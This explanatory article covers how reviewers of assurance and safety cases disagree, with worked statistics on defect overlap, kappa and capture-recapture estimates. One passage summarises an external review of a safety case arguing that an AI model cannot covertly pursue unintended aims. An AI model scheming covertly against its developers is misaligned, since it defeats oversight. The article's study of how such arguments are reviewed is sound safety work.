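# Disagreement among reviewers of the same assurance argument

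## What does a reviewer of an assurance argument judge, and how is agreement measured?

An assurance case is an argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety or security. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Developers write assurance cases for aircraft software, railways, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices, and a reviewer then judges whether each case succeeds. Two competent reviewers can read the same argument and raise different objections, believe its conclusion to different degrees or reach opposite decisions. Only a few small studies have measured how often this happens.

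A common definition of an assurance case comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. It defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The definition does not specify who must find the argument compelling.

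Individual reviewers had less to decide under older practice. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) describes a standard or guideline as essentially a list of the evidence that a developer must produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough, a question that a committee settled for everybody. In an assurance case, the developer supplies the reasons, which may be new each time and which few people may ever examine. Rushby broadly favours assurance cases, but his largest concern is how much independent review a custom-made case will get.

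### An invented argument about an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a rate that a nurse sets. The following argument about such a pump is invented and far shorter than a real one. Its top claim is that the pump's alarm prevents overdose by bringing a nurse in time if the pump delivers the drug faster than the nurse intended. The context, meaning the conditions under which the developer makes the claim, is adult patients on general hospital wards. Three lower claims support the top claim, each with its own evidence.

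| Lower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified every way in which the pump can deliver too fast. | A hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways in which a device can cause harm |
| The alarm sounds whenever the pump delivers too fast. | 200 tests in which engineers forced the pump to deliver too fast; the alarm sounded every time |
| A nurse stops the pump within two minutes of the alarm. | Field data from an earlier model of the pump |

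The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* that manufacturers submit a safety case with a new or modified infusion pump. The recommendation is not binding. In the guidance, a claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion, and the argument links the evidence to the claim. Many developers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, circles hold evidence, and arrows show what supports what.

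Most of the reviewer's work is judging the links, which Rushby divides into two kinds. An evidential step goes from evidence to a claim, such as from the 200 tests to the claim that the alarm sounds. A reasoning step goes from lower claims to a higher one. The reviewer needs to ask different questions about each kind.

For the evidential step, the reviewer judges how well the tests support the claim. The FDA's examples of why a pump may fail to alarm include a failed sensor, a wrongly set alarm threshold and a broken speaker. If the engineers ran 200 tests of a single cause of over-delivery, all with working sensors, the tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, discuss a similar problem with an imaginary pump whose alarm must sound 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Batteries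 drain faster when they are old or under a heavier electrical load, so testing only fresh batteries would be misleading. They also ask whether ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to respond in every clinical setting and whether anyone will hear the alarm over the other machines in the room, neither of which battery tests can establish.

The field data have a different weakness because they come from another pump. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), developers should justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. If the new pump has a quieter speaker, the response times that hospitals recorded for the old one may not apply.

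The reviewer also judges whether the top claim would follow if all three lower claims were true. Rushby suggests imagining a situation in which the top claim is false, then checking whether any lower claim rules it out. The FDA's list of hazards includes uncontrolled flow, which can happen when the pump sits much higher than the patient. A concentrated drug flowing freely might cause harm in less than two minutes, even if the alarm sounds throughout and a nurse arrives on schedule. None of the lower claims rules this out, so the argument lacks the premise that two minutes of the fastest possible delivery is harmless.

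A stated reason for doubt of this kind is called a defeater. An undercutting defeater, such as the point about free flow, is a reason to doubt that the lower claims or evidence support the claim. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, for instance a report of a patient who received an overdose while the alarm was ringing. The developer may be able to answer a defeater, for example by showing that a valve limits the flow so that no drug in the pump's library can do harm within two minutes. A defect is anything in the argument that actually weakens its support for the top claim, such as a fallacy, a missing premise or unsuitable evidence. Reviewers write down defeaters in the hope that they correspond to defects.

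### Who reviews, and what a review produces

Two parties normally review an assurance case before the system goes into use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the account of Tim Kelly, who developed GSN with colleagues at the University of York. In his account, the developer's organisation prepares and reviews the case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority considers a case acceptable if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning and no major weaknesses in the evidence. Acceptance may be required before work can go further. A customer or an independent auditor may also read the case.

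The GSN standard divides the review into four stages. The reviewer first identifies the argument, then checks its form (for circular reasoning, claims with no support, and evidence with no clear purpose), then checks that it is complete and clear enough to assess, and finally criticises its substance. Yu and colleagues note that each stage demands more effort and more knowledge of the field than the one before. This suggests that reviewers will agree fairly well on whether a claim has no support, and less well on whether field data from an old pump are relevant to a new one.

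Large assurance arguments are harder to review. Yu and colleagues cite a safety case for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Most reviewers also know less about the system than the people who built it. Faced with this much material, some reviewers comment on presentation instead of substance. Two reviewers of the same document may in effect have reviewed different parts of it, so their disagreement may not come from differences of judgment.

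A review can produce up to three results: a list of defects, a level of confidence, and a verdict. The level of confidence is how strongly the reviewer believes the top claim based on the argument, expressed in words ("high") or as a number (90%). The verdict is to accept, reject, or accept with conditions. Weinstock and Goodenough's test for acceptance draws on all three, since the reviewer must understand the case, be convinced that its arguments are sound and its evidence sufficient, and believe that it covers every relevant issue.

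A reviewer's verdict depends on both their confidence in a claim and the level of confidence required. Rushby describes the reviewer of an evidential step as weighing the evidence until it crosses a threshold, after which the claim counts as a "settled fact" for the rest of the argument. Where to set the threshold is a separate decision, and a lower one can be appropriate. DO-178C, for example, requires 71 objectives where a software failure could be catastrophic, and 69, 62 and 26 at the three less critical levels. A reviewer who is 90% confident in a claim can therefore accept it under one threshold and reject it under a higher one without being inconsistent.

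### Three ways to differ

Suppose reviewer A accepts the pump argument and reviewer B rejects it. At least three different histories could lie behind that.

A may have missed that the new pump has a quieter speaker. This detail appears only in an appendix to the design documents, and B read the appendix but A did not. If A had read it, A might have rejected the argument too.

Or both read the appendix but disagree about its importance. A reasons that the wards and staffing are the same as before and that a slightly quieter alarm will still bring a nurse. B imagines a room where six other devices are sounding and regards the field data as worthless. Such disagreements can be hard to settle because the reviewers may have no common scale. Rushby argues that nobody can estimate the size of a doubt about a reasoning step, because the doubt comes from a missing premise, and anyone who knew the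 premise should have added it to the argument. He proposes requiring that the lower claims in each reasoning step strictly imply the higher one, so that all remaining doubt is about the evidence. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

The remaining possibility is that A and B see the same defects and give them the same weight, but need different levels of confidence. Suppose both take the claim that the alarm sounds to mean that it fails in fewer than one in 100 over-deliveries. If the failure rate were exactly one in 100, the chance of 200 tests without a failure would be 0.99 to the power 200, or about 0.13. On the usual calculation, which assumes that the tests are independent and typical of real use, 200 tests without a failure therefore give about 87% confidence in the claim. A requires 80% and accepts the claim, while B requires 95% and rejects it. Another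 99 tests without a failure would satisfy B, because 95% confidence takes 299.

A accepts and B rejects in all three histories, so telling them apart requires the lists of defects, a rating of how serious each reviewer thought a shared defect was, and the levels of confidence each reached and required. Verdicts can also match when the reviewers found no defect in common, as when A rejects the argument because of the free-flow hazard and B rejects it because of the field data. A developer who repairs only what A found will still face B's objection at the next review.

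### Agreement on lists of defects

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different reviewers give the same judgment of the same item. The right measure depends on what the reviewers produced.

The natural measure of agreement between two lists of defects is overlap, the number of defects both reviewers found divided by the number of distinct defects either found. If A lists six defects in the pump argument, B lists five, and three appear on both lists, there are eight distinct defects and the overlap is 3/8, or 38%. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, use the same formula for evaluators looking for usability problems in software and call it any-2 agreement. In one of their examples, two evaluators found 14 and 17 problems, with 10 in common, so the overlap is 10/21, or 48%. For more than two evaluators, they average the overlap over all pairs.

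A difference in length between two lists limits how much they can overlap. If A lists 20 defects and B lists 5, overlap cannot exceed 25%, even if A found everything B found. In Lewis and Sauro's data, one evaluator listed 26 problems and another listed 14, so their overlap could not exceed 54%. It was 25%. Overlap also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. "The tests took place in a quiet laboratory" and "there is no evidence that a nurse would hear the alarm" might count as one defect or two, and a generous matcher will report more agreement than a strict one from the same lists. According to Lewis and Sauro, no one has published a standard error specifically for this measure, so a reader cannot easily tell how far off a figure from a small study might be.

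The chance-corrected statistics described below are unsuitable for such lists because they need a count of the items on which both reviewers said no. For defects, that is the number both reviewers missed, which nobody knows, though one can try to estimate it from how far the lists overlap. Entering zero instead gives meaningless results, because kappa can then never exceed 0. For the pair of evaluators who shared 10 problems out of 21, it would be −0.32, as if they had agreed less than expected by chance.

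A low overlap can also reflect useful differences between reviewers. To counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, Rushby advises putting the case before several reviewers with different points of view. Such reviewers should produce different lists, and together they find more. However, a low overlap does cast doubt on the completeness of any single list.

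### Agreement on verdicts and ratings

Verdicts are easier to compare because every reviewer gives one for every argument. Suppose A and B both review the same 20 arguments.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| A rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of arguments on which the verdicts match, here (14 + 1)/20 = 0.75. Because A accepts 85% of the arguments and B accepts 80%, their verdicts would match most of the time even if neither reviewer read the arguments. If A and B assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept with probability 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and both would reject with probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.71.

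Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was available above chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.04 / 0.29, or about 0.14. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. In the conventional labels that Lewis and Sauro quote, 0.14 is "slight" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

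A and B agreed on 15 of the 20 arguments, which is barely better than chance. Because almost every verdict was the same, chance alone would have produced about 14.2 matches. That left room for only 5.8 more, and A and B achieved 0.8 of those. If the verdicts had split about evenly, with 8 arguments that both accepted, 7 that both rejected and the same 5 disagreements, chance agreement would have fallen to 0.50 and kappa would have risen to 0.50.

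Kappa is not always low when most verdicts fall into one category. Lewis and Sauro report two people who sorted 52 customer comments by whether they concerned the look of a website. Both said no on 47 comments, both said yes on 3, and they differed on 2. Chance agreement was 0.86, but kappa still reached 0.73 because they mostly picked out the same rare items. A and B mostly rejected different arguments. Of the 20 arguments, six were rejected by at least one of them, but only one was rejected by both. Raw agreement conceals this, though it is the important fact about the table for anyone who relies on review to stop bad arguments.

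In a lopsided table, a single changed verdict can also shift kappa substantially. If A had accepted the one argument that both rejected, raw agreement would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.70 and kappa from 0.14 to −0.15. The standard-error formula that Lewis and Sauro use gives a 95% interval for the original kappa of roughly −0.29 to 0.57, which ranges from worse than chance to moderate agreement. Lopsided tables are probably normal in this field, since a developer who has already reviewed an argument will seldom submit it if they expect it to fail. Studies of verdicts should therefore report all four counts, and readers given only a kappa or a percentage should look for them.

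Ordered scales need a further refinement. Accept, accept with conditions and reject form an order, and a reviewer who accepts is closer to one who accepts with conditions than to one who rejects. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. Weighted kappa gives each pair of ratings a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and then compares the total observed penalty with the total that chance would give:

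weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Take another invented set of 20 arguments.

| | B accepts | B accepts with conditions | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| A accepts with conditions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A rejects | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The verdicts match on 13 arguments and are one step apart on the other 7. Ordinary kappa is 0.41. Weighted kappa is 0.54 if the penalty is the number of steps between verdicts, and 0.67 if the penalty is the square of that number. All three figures come from the same 20 pairs of verdicts, so a weighted kappa means little unless the reader knows the weights. The same is true when reviewers rate their confidence in words (low, medium, high) or give scores, such as the one Yu and colleagues asked language models to give, from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for one too flawed to support certification.

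For more than two reviewers, a common choice is Fleiss' kappa. It measures the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same verdict on an argument, averaged over all the arguments and corrected for the agreement expected by chance from the pooled rate of each verdict. Suppose five reviewers judge four arguments, and the votes to accept and reject split 5–0, 4–1, 4–1 and 3–2. Five reviewers form ten pairs, so the shares of agreeing pairs are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, with an average of 0.65. Sixteen of the 20 votes are to accept, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is about −0.09. Kappa is near zero even though a majority accepted every argument, because the few rejections are spread across the arguments roughly as they would be by chance.

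### Strictness, repetition and accuracy

Fleiss' kappa pools the reviewers, so it doesn't show whether one of them rejects more than the rest. A severity difference exists when one reviewer consistently tends to judge more strictly than another. There is hardly any in the first table of 20 arguments, because A rejects three arguments and B four, and each rejects some of the five on which they disagree. If B instead rejected all five disputed arguments and A accepted them, raw agreement would still be 0.75, but B would reject every argument that A rejects. Changing the level of confidence B requires might then remove all the disagreement, but a similar change would do little for the original pair.

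When reviewers give their confidence as a number, one can be consistently harsher than the other, and an analysis that relies on correlation alone will miss it. If reviewer A gives five arguments 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60% and reviewer B gives them 85, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, their scores correlate perfectly even though B is 10 points lower on every argument. At a gate that requires 75%, A passes three of the five and B passes two.

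A reviewer may also judge the same item differently on two occasions, which is called repeat variation. Without an estimate of it, one cannot tell how much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from lasting differences between them. Suppose A and B hold the same underlying view of every argument, but each independently gives the opposite verdict one time in ten through tiredness or inattention. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of arguments and disagree on 18%. Each would also differ from their own earlier verdicts on 18%. Researchers who compared only A with B would find disagreement on nearly a fifth of the arguments, and might look for a cause in the reviewers' training or background when neither was responsible. Repeat variation is not easy to measure, since a reviewer who remembers the first verdict may just repeat it.

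None of these measures shows that the reviewers are right. A and B may both accept the pump argument because neither thought of free flow, and that still counts as agreement. Reviewers with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so very high agreement can even be a reason for suspicion. Disagreement does limit how accurate the reviewers can be. If each argument has one correct verdict, one of the two reviewers must be wrong whenever they disagree. Raw agreement of 0.75 means they disagree on a quarter of the arguments, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%, and it could be as low as 12.5%. That upper limit assumes that both reviewers require the same level of confidence. If they don't, each may be right by their own standard.

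A reviewer can be right that an argument is defective even though the pump is safe, because the missing premise happens to be true. The dangerous error is to accept a defective argument for an unsafe system. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case that Rushby calls egregiously flawed, and one of the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing everyone on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the enquiry, found that safety cases were often exercises in compliance that gave only "paper safety". Accidents expose some false claims, but years without an accident do not prove a claim true. The FDA also checks the arguments in a safety case against reports from pumps already on the market, which helps most when the new pump resembles the old ones.

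Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by planting defects themselves. If they write the pump argument without the two-minute premise, they know of at least one defect that every reviewer ought to find, and they can count how many reviewers find it.

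## Do reviewers find the same defects in the same argument?

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) contains one of the few published comparisons of two reviewers' defect lists, although the researchers were studying whether faulty reasoning is common in industry's safety arguments. A fallacy is a defect in which the reasoning fails to support its conclusion. Two of the four researchers, Reviewer A and Reviewer B, independently read three real safety cases and recorded every fallacy they noticed, but their lists had little in common.

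### Two readers and three safety cases

The team chose the three cases from eight publicly available ones because a reader could follow them without expert knowledge of the field. Two were preliminary cases from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The claim in the separation case was that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them, which would make room for more traffic. The claim in the whole-airspace case was that Europe's airspace would stay as safe under one organisation as it was under many. The repository case came from Switzerland, and its claim was that a layer of clay was stable enough to hold radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years.

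Each reviewer highlighted passages that seemed faulty and noted why, using his knowledge of fallacies from philosophy. The two then combined their notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues published how many fallacies each reviewer found and the total number of distinct fallacies, but not how many both reviewers found. That number is the sum of the two reviewers' counts minus the distinct total. In the separation case, it is 15 + 18 − 29 = 4.

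| Safety case | What they read | A found | B found | Distinct | Found by both (derived) | Overlap (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Repository | 22 pages of text | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The subtraction would give the wrong figures if the counts for A and B included other fallacies that the reviewers later withdrew. A footnote marks the withdrawn entry in the repository case, and the other two cases have no such footnote, so the figures are probably right.

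Across all three cases, the reviewers' lists had 8 of 45 fallacies in common, or 18%. Each reviewer found about 60% of the combined list, so a developer who asked only one of them for a review would not have learned of the other 40%.

A and B did agree that the repository case was the most compelling of the three, although A had criticisms of it and B had none. Two people picking a favourite at random from three would agree a third of the time. Greenwell and colleagues point out that a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the safety case did not say which scenarios the panel had rejected or why. Readers who trust the panel may not see this as a gap.

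### One defect or fifteen?

In the separation case, 16 of the 29 fallacies were of a type called "using the wrong reasons", in which the evidence offered for a claim is not relevant to it. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training had a valid design. Only one of the four premises under it was relevant. The other three were that someone had specified various aspects of the training, which does not show that the design is valid.

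Fifteen of those 16 fallacies concerned a single inference that the argument used repeatedly. B flagged it every time, while A flagged it the first few times and then decided to ignore it. The published counts imply that A flagged it four times, and that these four instances are the only fallacies in the separation case on both lists.

The overlap between these two readings of the same nine pages therefore depends heavily on how one counts the repeated inference. If A had carried on flagging it, both reviewers would have recorded it 15 times, and the overlap would have been 15/29, or 52%. If it counts as one defect, A found 12 defects and B found 4, and they shared 1 out of 15, or 7%. Counting types of fallacy instead gives 33%, because A reported five types and B three, and they shared two of the six.

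Counting the inference once also makes A seem the more thorough reviewer. A found three times as many separate defects as B, although B recorded more instances.

A developer who has to repair the argument needs to know about every instance. But to compare whether reviewers notice the same problems, it makes more sense to count the inference once, because A had clearly noticed it and the 11 instances A left unmarked only reflect how A took notes. The drawback is that a flaw affecting 15 places in the argument then counts the same as a flaw affecting one.

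The whole-airspace case has a milder form of the same problem. Both reviewers objected that it inferred the safety of the whole airspace from the safety of each region, without addressing handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions. Two separate arguments in the case had this gap, and the reviewers recorded it twice. If it is counted once, the overlap falls from 4/14 to 3/13, or 23%.

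Counts by type can also suggest agreement where there was none. In the separation case, each reviewer flagged two passages for ambiguous or misleading language, but none of the passages were the same. Ambiguity may be unusually hard to agree on, since a reader who sees only one meaning in a sentence has nothing to report. The reviewers agreed more on the whole-airspace case, though, where A flagged two passages for their language and B flagged six, including both of A's.

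Overlap between the fallacy categories is another source of error. Reviewer A reported four hasty generalisations in the separation case and reviewer B reported none. The team later dropped that category because its definition was broad enough to cover most of the others. If A called a passage a hasty generalisation and B called the same passage an omission of key evidence, the table might count two fallacies where there was one. Greenwell and colleagues do not explain how they treated such pairs. The effect can't be large here, because B recorded only three fallacies in the separation case apart from the repeated inference.

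### Estimating how many defects both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

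For the separation case, the calculation has three steps:

1. Treat the 15 fallacies that A found as the marked fish.
2. B found 4 of those 15, which suggests that B finds about 27% of the fallacies in the argument.
3. B found 18 in all. If 18 is 27% of the total, the total is 18 ÷ (4/15) = 67.5, or about 68.

Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common gives the same answer (15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5). The reviewers found 29 distinct fallacies between them, so the estimate implies that there are about 39 more that neither found.

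This simple formula tends to overestimate the total when the number in common is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count before the calculation and subtracts one from the result, which gives (16 × 19)/5 − 1, or about 60. That would leave 31 fallacies unnoticed. The usual standard error for this estimate is about 18, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 25 to 94. The lower end is below the 29 fallacies the reviewers had already found.

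Even that wide interval is too optimistic, because it is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is that B was equally likely to find any of the fallacies on A's list, but B found all four instances of the repeated inference and none of the other 11 fallacies. The 27% in the second step is an average of 100% and zero, so it doesn't describe B's performance on either group.

The method also assumes that fallacies are found independently, but 15 of these were instances of the same inference. It further assumes that a reviewer who doesn't record a fallacy has missed it, but A left 11 unmarked on purpose. The next table shows how much the estimate changes depending on how the repeated inference is treated.

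| Treatment of the repeated inference | A | B | Both | Distinct | Simple estimate | With Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 | 60 |
| A gets credit for every instance | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Counts as one defect | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 | 32 |
| Left out | 11 | 3 | 0 | 14 | none (division by zero) | 47 |

With Chapman's correction, the number of fallacies that both reviewers missed could be 2, 17, 31 or 33, depending on a choice about bookkeeping.

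The method can also mislead when one reviewer finds nothing, as in the repository case. Two of A's criticisms survived the discussion and B had none, so Chapman's formula gives (3 × 1)/1 − 1 = 2, the number already found. When B's list is empty, the formula always returns the number of criticisms A found, so the match is not evidence that the list is complete. The method does better in the whole-airspace case, where the estimates are 20 and 19, against 14 fallacies found, and change little if the gap about handovers is counted once.

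Two other assumptions are doubtful in almost any review. Some defects are easier to see than others, and reviewers with similar backgrounds will tend to see the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. False alarms usually make it too high, since a mistaken complaint lengthens one list and is unlikely to appear on the other. The reviewers later judged one of A's three complaints about the repository case to be a false alarm. Because the estimate could be too low or too high, 60 can't safely be treated as an upper or lower limit for the separation case.

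If the reviewers were right about what counts as a fallacy, their lists show that A missed at least 3 defects in the separation case and B missed at least 11, counting the repeated inference once.

### How far the result generalises

Greenwell and colleagues call the disparity between the reviewers significant, but they used two reviewers to get a more complete list of defects, not to measure consistency. If they had wanted to measure it, they would presumably have told reviewer A to keep flagging the repeated inference.

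Both reviewers belonged to the same research team, which expected to find fallacies. The team suggests that A may have found a wider variety of fallacies because A had more training in logic. Nobody had an independent list of the true defects. The reviewers decided by discussion what counted as a fallacy, so a mistake they both made would go uncorrected.

They also read only the GSN diagrams of the two air-traffic cases, so a claim that looked poorly supported may have had better support in the surrounding text. They examined the form of the arguments without assessing the safety of the systems, so the study doesn't cover defects that require knowledge of the field, such as a pump alarm that a nurse wouldn't hear. The study is good evidence that two capable readers can produce very different lists of defects, but one pair of readers and three arguments are too few to establish how often that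 happens.

### Later reviews and planted defects

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a more recent review, in which an outside team of six assessed a safety case published by Google DeepMind over three months. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, partly to prevent groupthink.

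The members agreed at that stage that the case was incomplete. Their initial doubts already included many of the problems the team later worked out in detail, "at least when aggregated across the observations of all the team". That qualification suggests no single member had noticed them all, and members with more relevant experience noticed more. Barrett and colleagues do not publish the individual lists, so readers cannot calculate the overlap.

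At the end of the project, the team went back to the initial doubts and found several significant ones that its structured review had not developed. For instance, someone had objected that the case treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. A group can therefore fail to follow up on a defect that one of its members has found.

Ordinary reviews seldom produce data on agreement because duplicated work is expensive. When Barrett's team checked the logic of the argument, two members took different branches and then criticised each other's work. This was a sensible use of two people, but it meant they never searched the same material independently.

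An experiment with planted defects would avoid several of the problems in the Greenwell data, since the experimenters could plant each defect only once and give the same argument to many reviewers. They could also estimate the number of other defects without a second reviewer. Suppose they plant 10 defects in the infusion pump argument, and a reviewer finds 6 of them along with 9 that were already there. If the planted defects are as hard to find as the others, the reviewer found about 60% of all the defects, and the argument originally had about 9/0.6 = 15. But the planted defects may be easier to find, because the experimenters may choose ones that are easy to describe.

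Greenwell and colleagues planned something close to this. They would give students and professional engineers a set of safety arguments, ask them to mark the fallacious ones, and compare people who had the team's list of fallacy types with people who did not. The design would measure accuracy, although a reviewer who only has to mark an argument as fallacious can be right for the wrong reason. It is unclear whether the trials took place. It is hard to find published experiments in which researchers plant defects in assurance arguments and count how many reviewers notice them.

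Researchers have little existing material to work with. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They often found partial assurance cases that didn't mention defeaters. Even after adding arguments they had written themselves about small drones, they had only six arguments in total.

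Better records might make it possible to measure agreement from ordinary reviews. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), the same group says that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and proposes a standard form for them. The form records the doubt, the part of the system it affects, the reason for it and the person who raised it. If two reviewers filled in these forms separately, a third person could match their lists with less guesswork. The group has tried the form on two case studies and leaves user studies for future work.

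Language models can review an argument many times at low cost, but the available tests do not show whether they find the same defects. Yu and colleagues graded four models' reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) report that automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers, though scientific peer review is a different setting.

### Do people agree on whether a defeater is any good?

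There is somewhat more evidence about the easier task of judging defeaters that reviewers are given. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases. One was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage.

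Each defeater had three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. Human raters gave each part 0 if it was missing or did not meet the requirements, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for the accelerator was that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect stray particles from the beam. It received 2 for what and where, but 1 for why, because the only reason given was that the system might fail.

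Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far two raters agreed. Viger's later slides mention three reviewers, but Rohlinger and colleagues report ratings from two. They count 75 defeaters for the cruise control and 97 for the accelerator, one more than the original total.

| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, accelerator |
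|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Agreement was highest on where the flaw lies. This fits the expectation that reviewers agree more readily on form, since a rater can check fairly mechanically whether a defeater points to a particular claim.

The raters gave the same mark to 42 of 75 reasons for the cruise-control defeaters, compared with about 43 expected by chance. For the accelerator, they matched on 61 of 97, compared with about 55 by chance. The standard-error formula that Lewis and Sauro use gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.24 to 0.19 and −0.04 to 0.34 for these two kappas, so agreement was not clearly better than chance in either case.

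The raters were about equally strict when judging reasons, so strictness doesn't explain their disagreement there. One gave the top mark to 55 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters and the other to 50, but often to different ones. Strictness did matter when they judged what the flaw was. In a subset of 50 accelerator defeaters, most of which the raters had disagreed about, one rater marked 27 as generic and the other marked 8.

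Rohlinger and colleagues propose a trained classifier as a more objective judge. They report that it agrees with each rater better than the raters agree with each other, but they tested this mainly on defeaters the raters had disagreed about, so agreement between the raters was bound to be poor. The classifier also gave 86 of the 92 defeaters in the test the top mark for the reason, which largely explains its consistency.

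These ratings measure how well a defeater is expressed, and a specific, well-reasoned defeater can still be wrong. Viger and colleagues therefore also asked the developers of the two assurance cases to judge the defeaters, and they confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. The developers knew the systems best, but they were judging criticisms of their own work, so some of the other 75% may have been sound.

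A smaller study, reported in slides by Viger (2025) also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, compared the defeaters found by people and by a model. Eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of all the distinct defeaters, the remaining 47% came from both, a far larger overlap than between the two human reviewers in any of the Greenwell cases. However, the practitioners were using the model's suggestions in their work, so the two lists may not have been independent.

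## Do reviewers reach the same confidence in the same argument?

Reviewers may find different defects in an argument but be equally confident in its conclusion because each considers the defects they found minor, or find the same defects but differ in confidence because they weigh them differently. The overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects is therefore a poor guide to whether they are equally confident, so researchers have to measure confidence separately. Few have done so, and the study with the most detailed figures compared each reviewer's answers with their own earlier answers, not with other reviewers' answers.

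### Students who rated the same conclusion twice

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, describe a method in which a reviewer rates each part of an argument on two scales and a formula combines the ratings into one for the top claim. The decision scale has four levels (acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable) and reflects the balance of evidence for and against. The confidence scale has six levels, from "for sure" down to "lack of confidence", and reflects how much more evidence the reviewer would need to be certain of the decision. Confidence has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since a reviewer can be highly confident that a claim is rejectable.

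Cyra and Górski ran an experiment to tune their formulas. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. Each student received five small arguments with the premises already rated, so the students did not have to judge the evidence behind them. Where an argument included a warrant, the stated reason why the premises support the conclusion, the students rated that first, and one group also gave each premise a weight. The students then rated the conclusion. In the pump argument, for instance, the experimenters might have told a student to treat the claim that the alarm sounds as acceptable with very high confidence, and the claim that a nurse responds in time as tolerable with low confidence. The student would then have rated the claim that the alarm prevents overdose.

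Each argument came with ten different sets of ratings for its premises, so each student made 50 judgments. Each student then repeated ten of them, chosen at random. Three groups of students each handled a different kind of reasoning. The table gives the typical difference between a student's first and second answers, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring levels on the scale.

| Kind of argument | Students analysed | Change in confidence (six levels) | Change in decision (four levels) |
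|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent arguments for one claim | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Premises that each cover part of the claim | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

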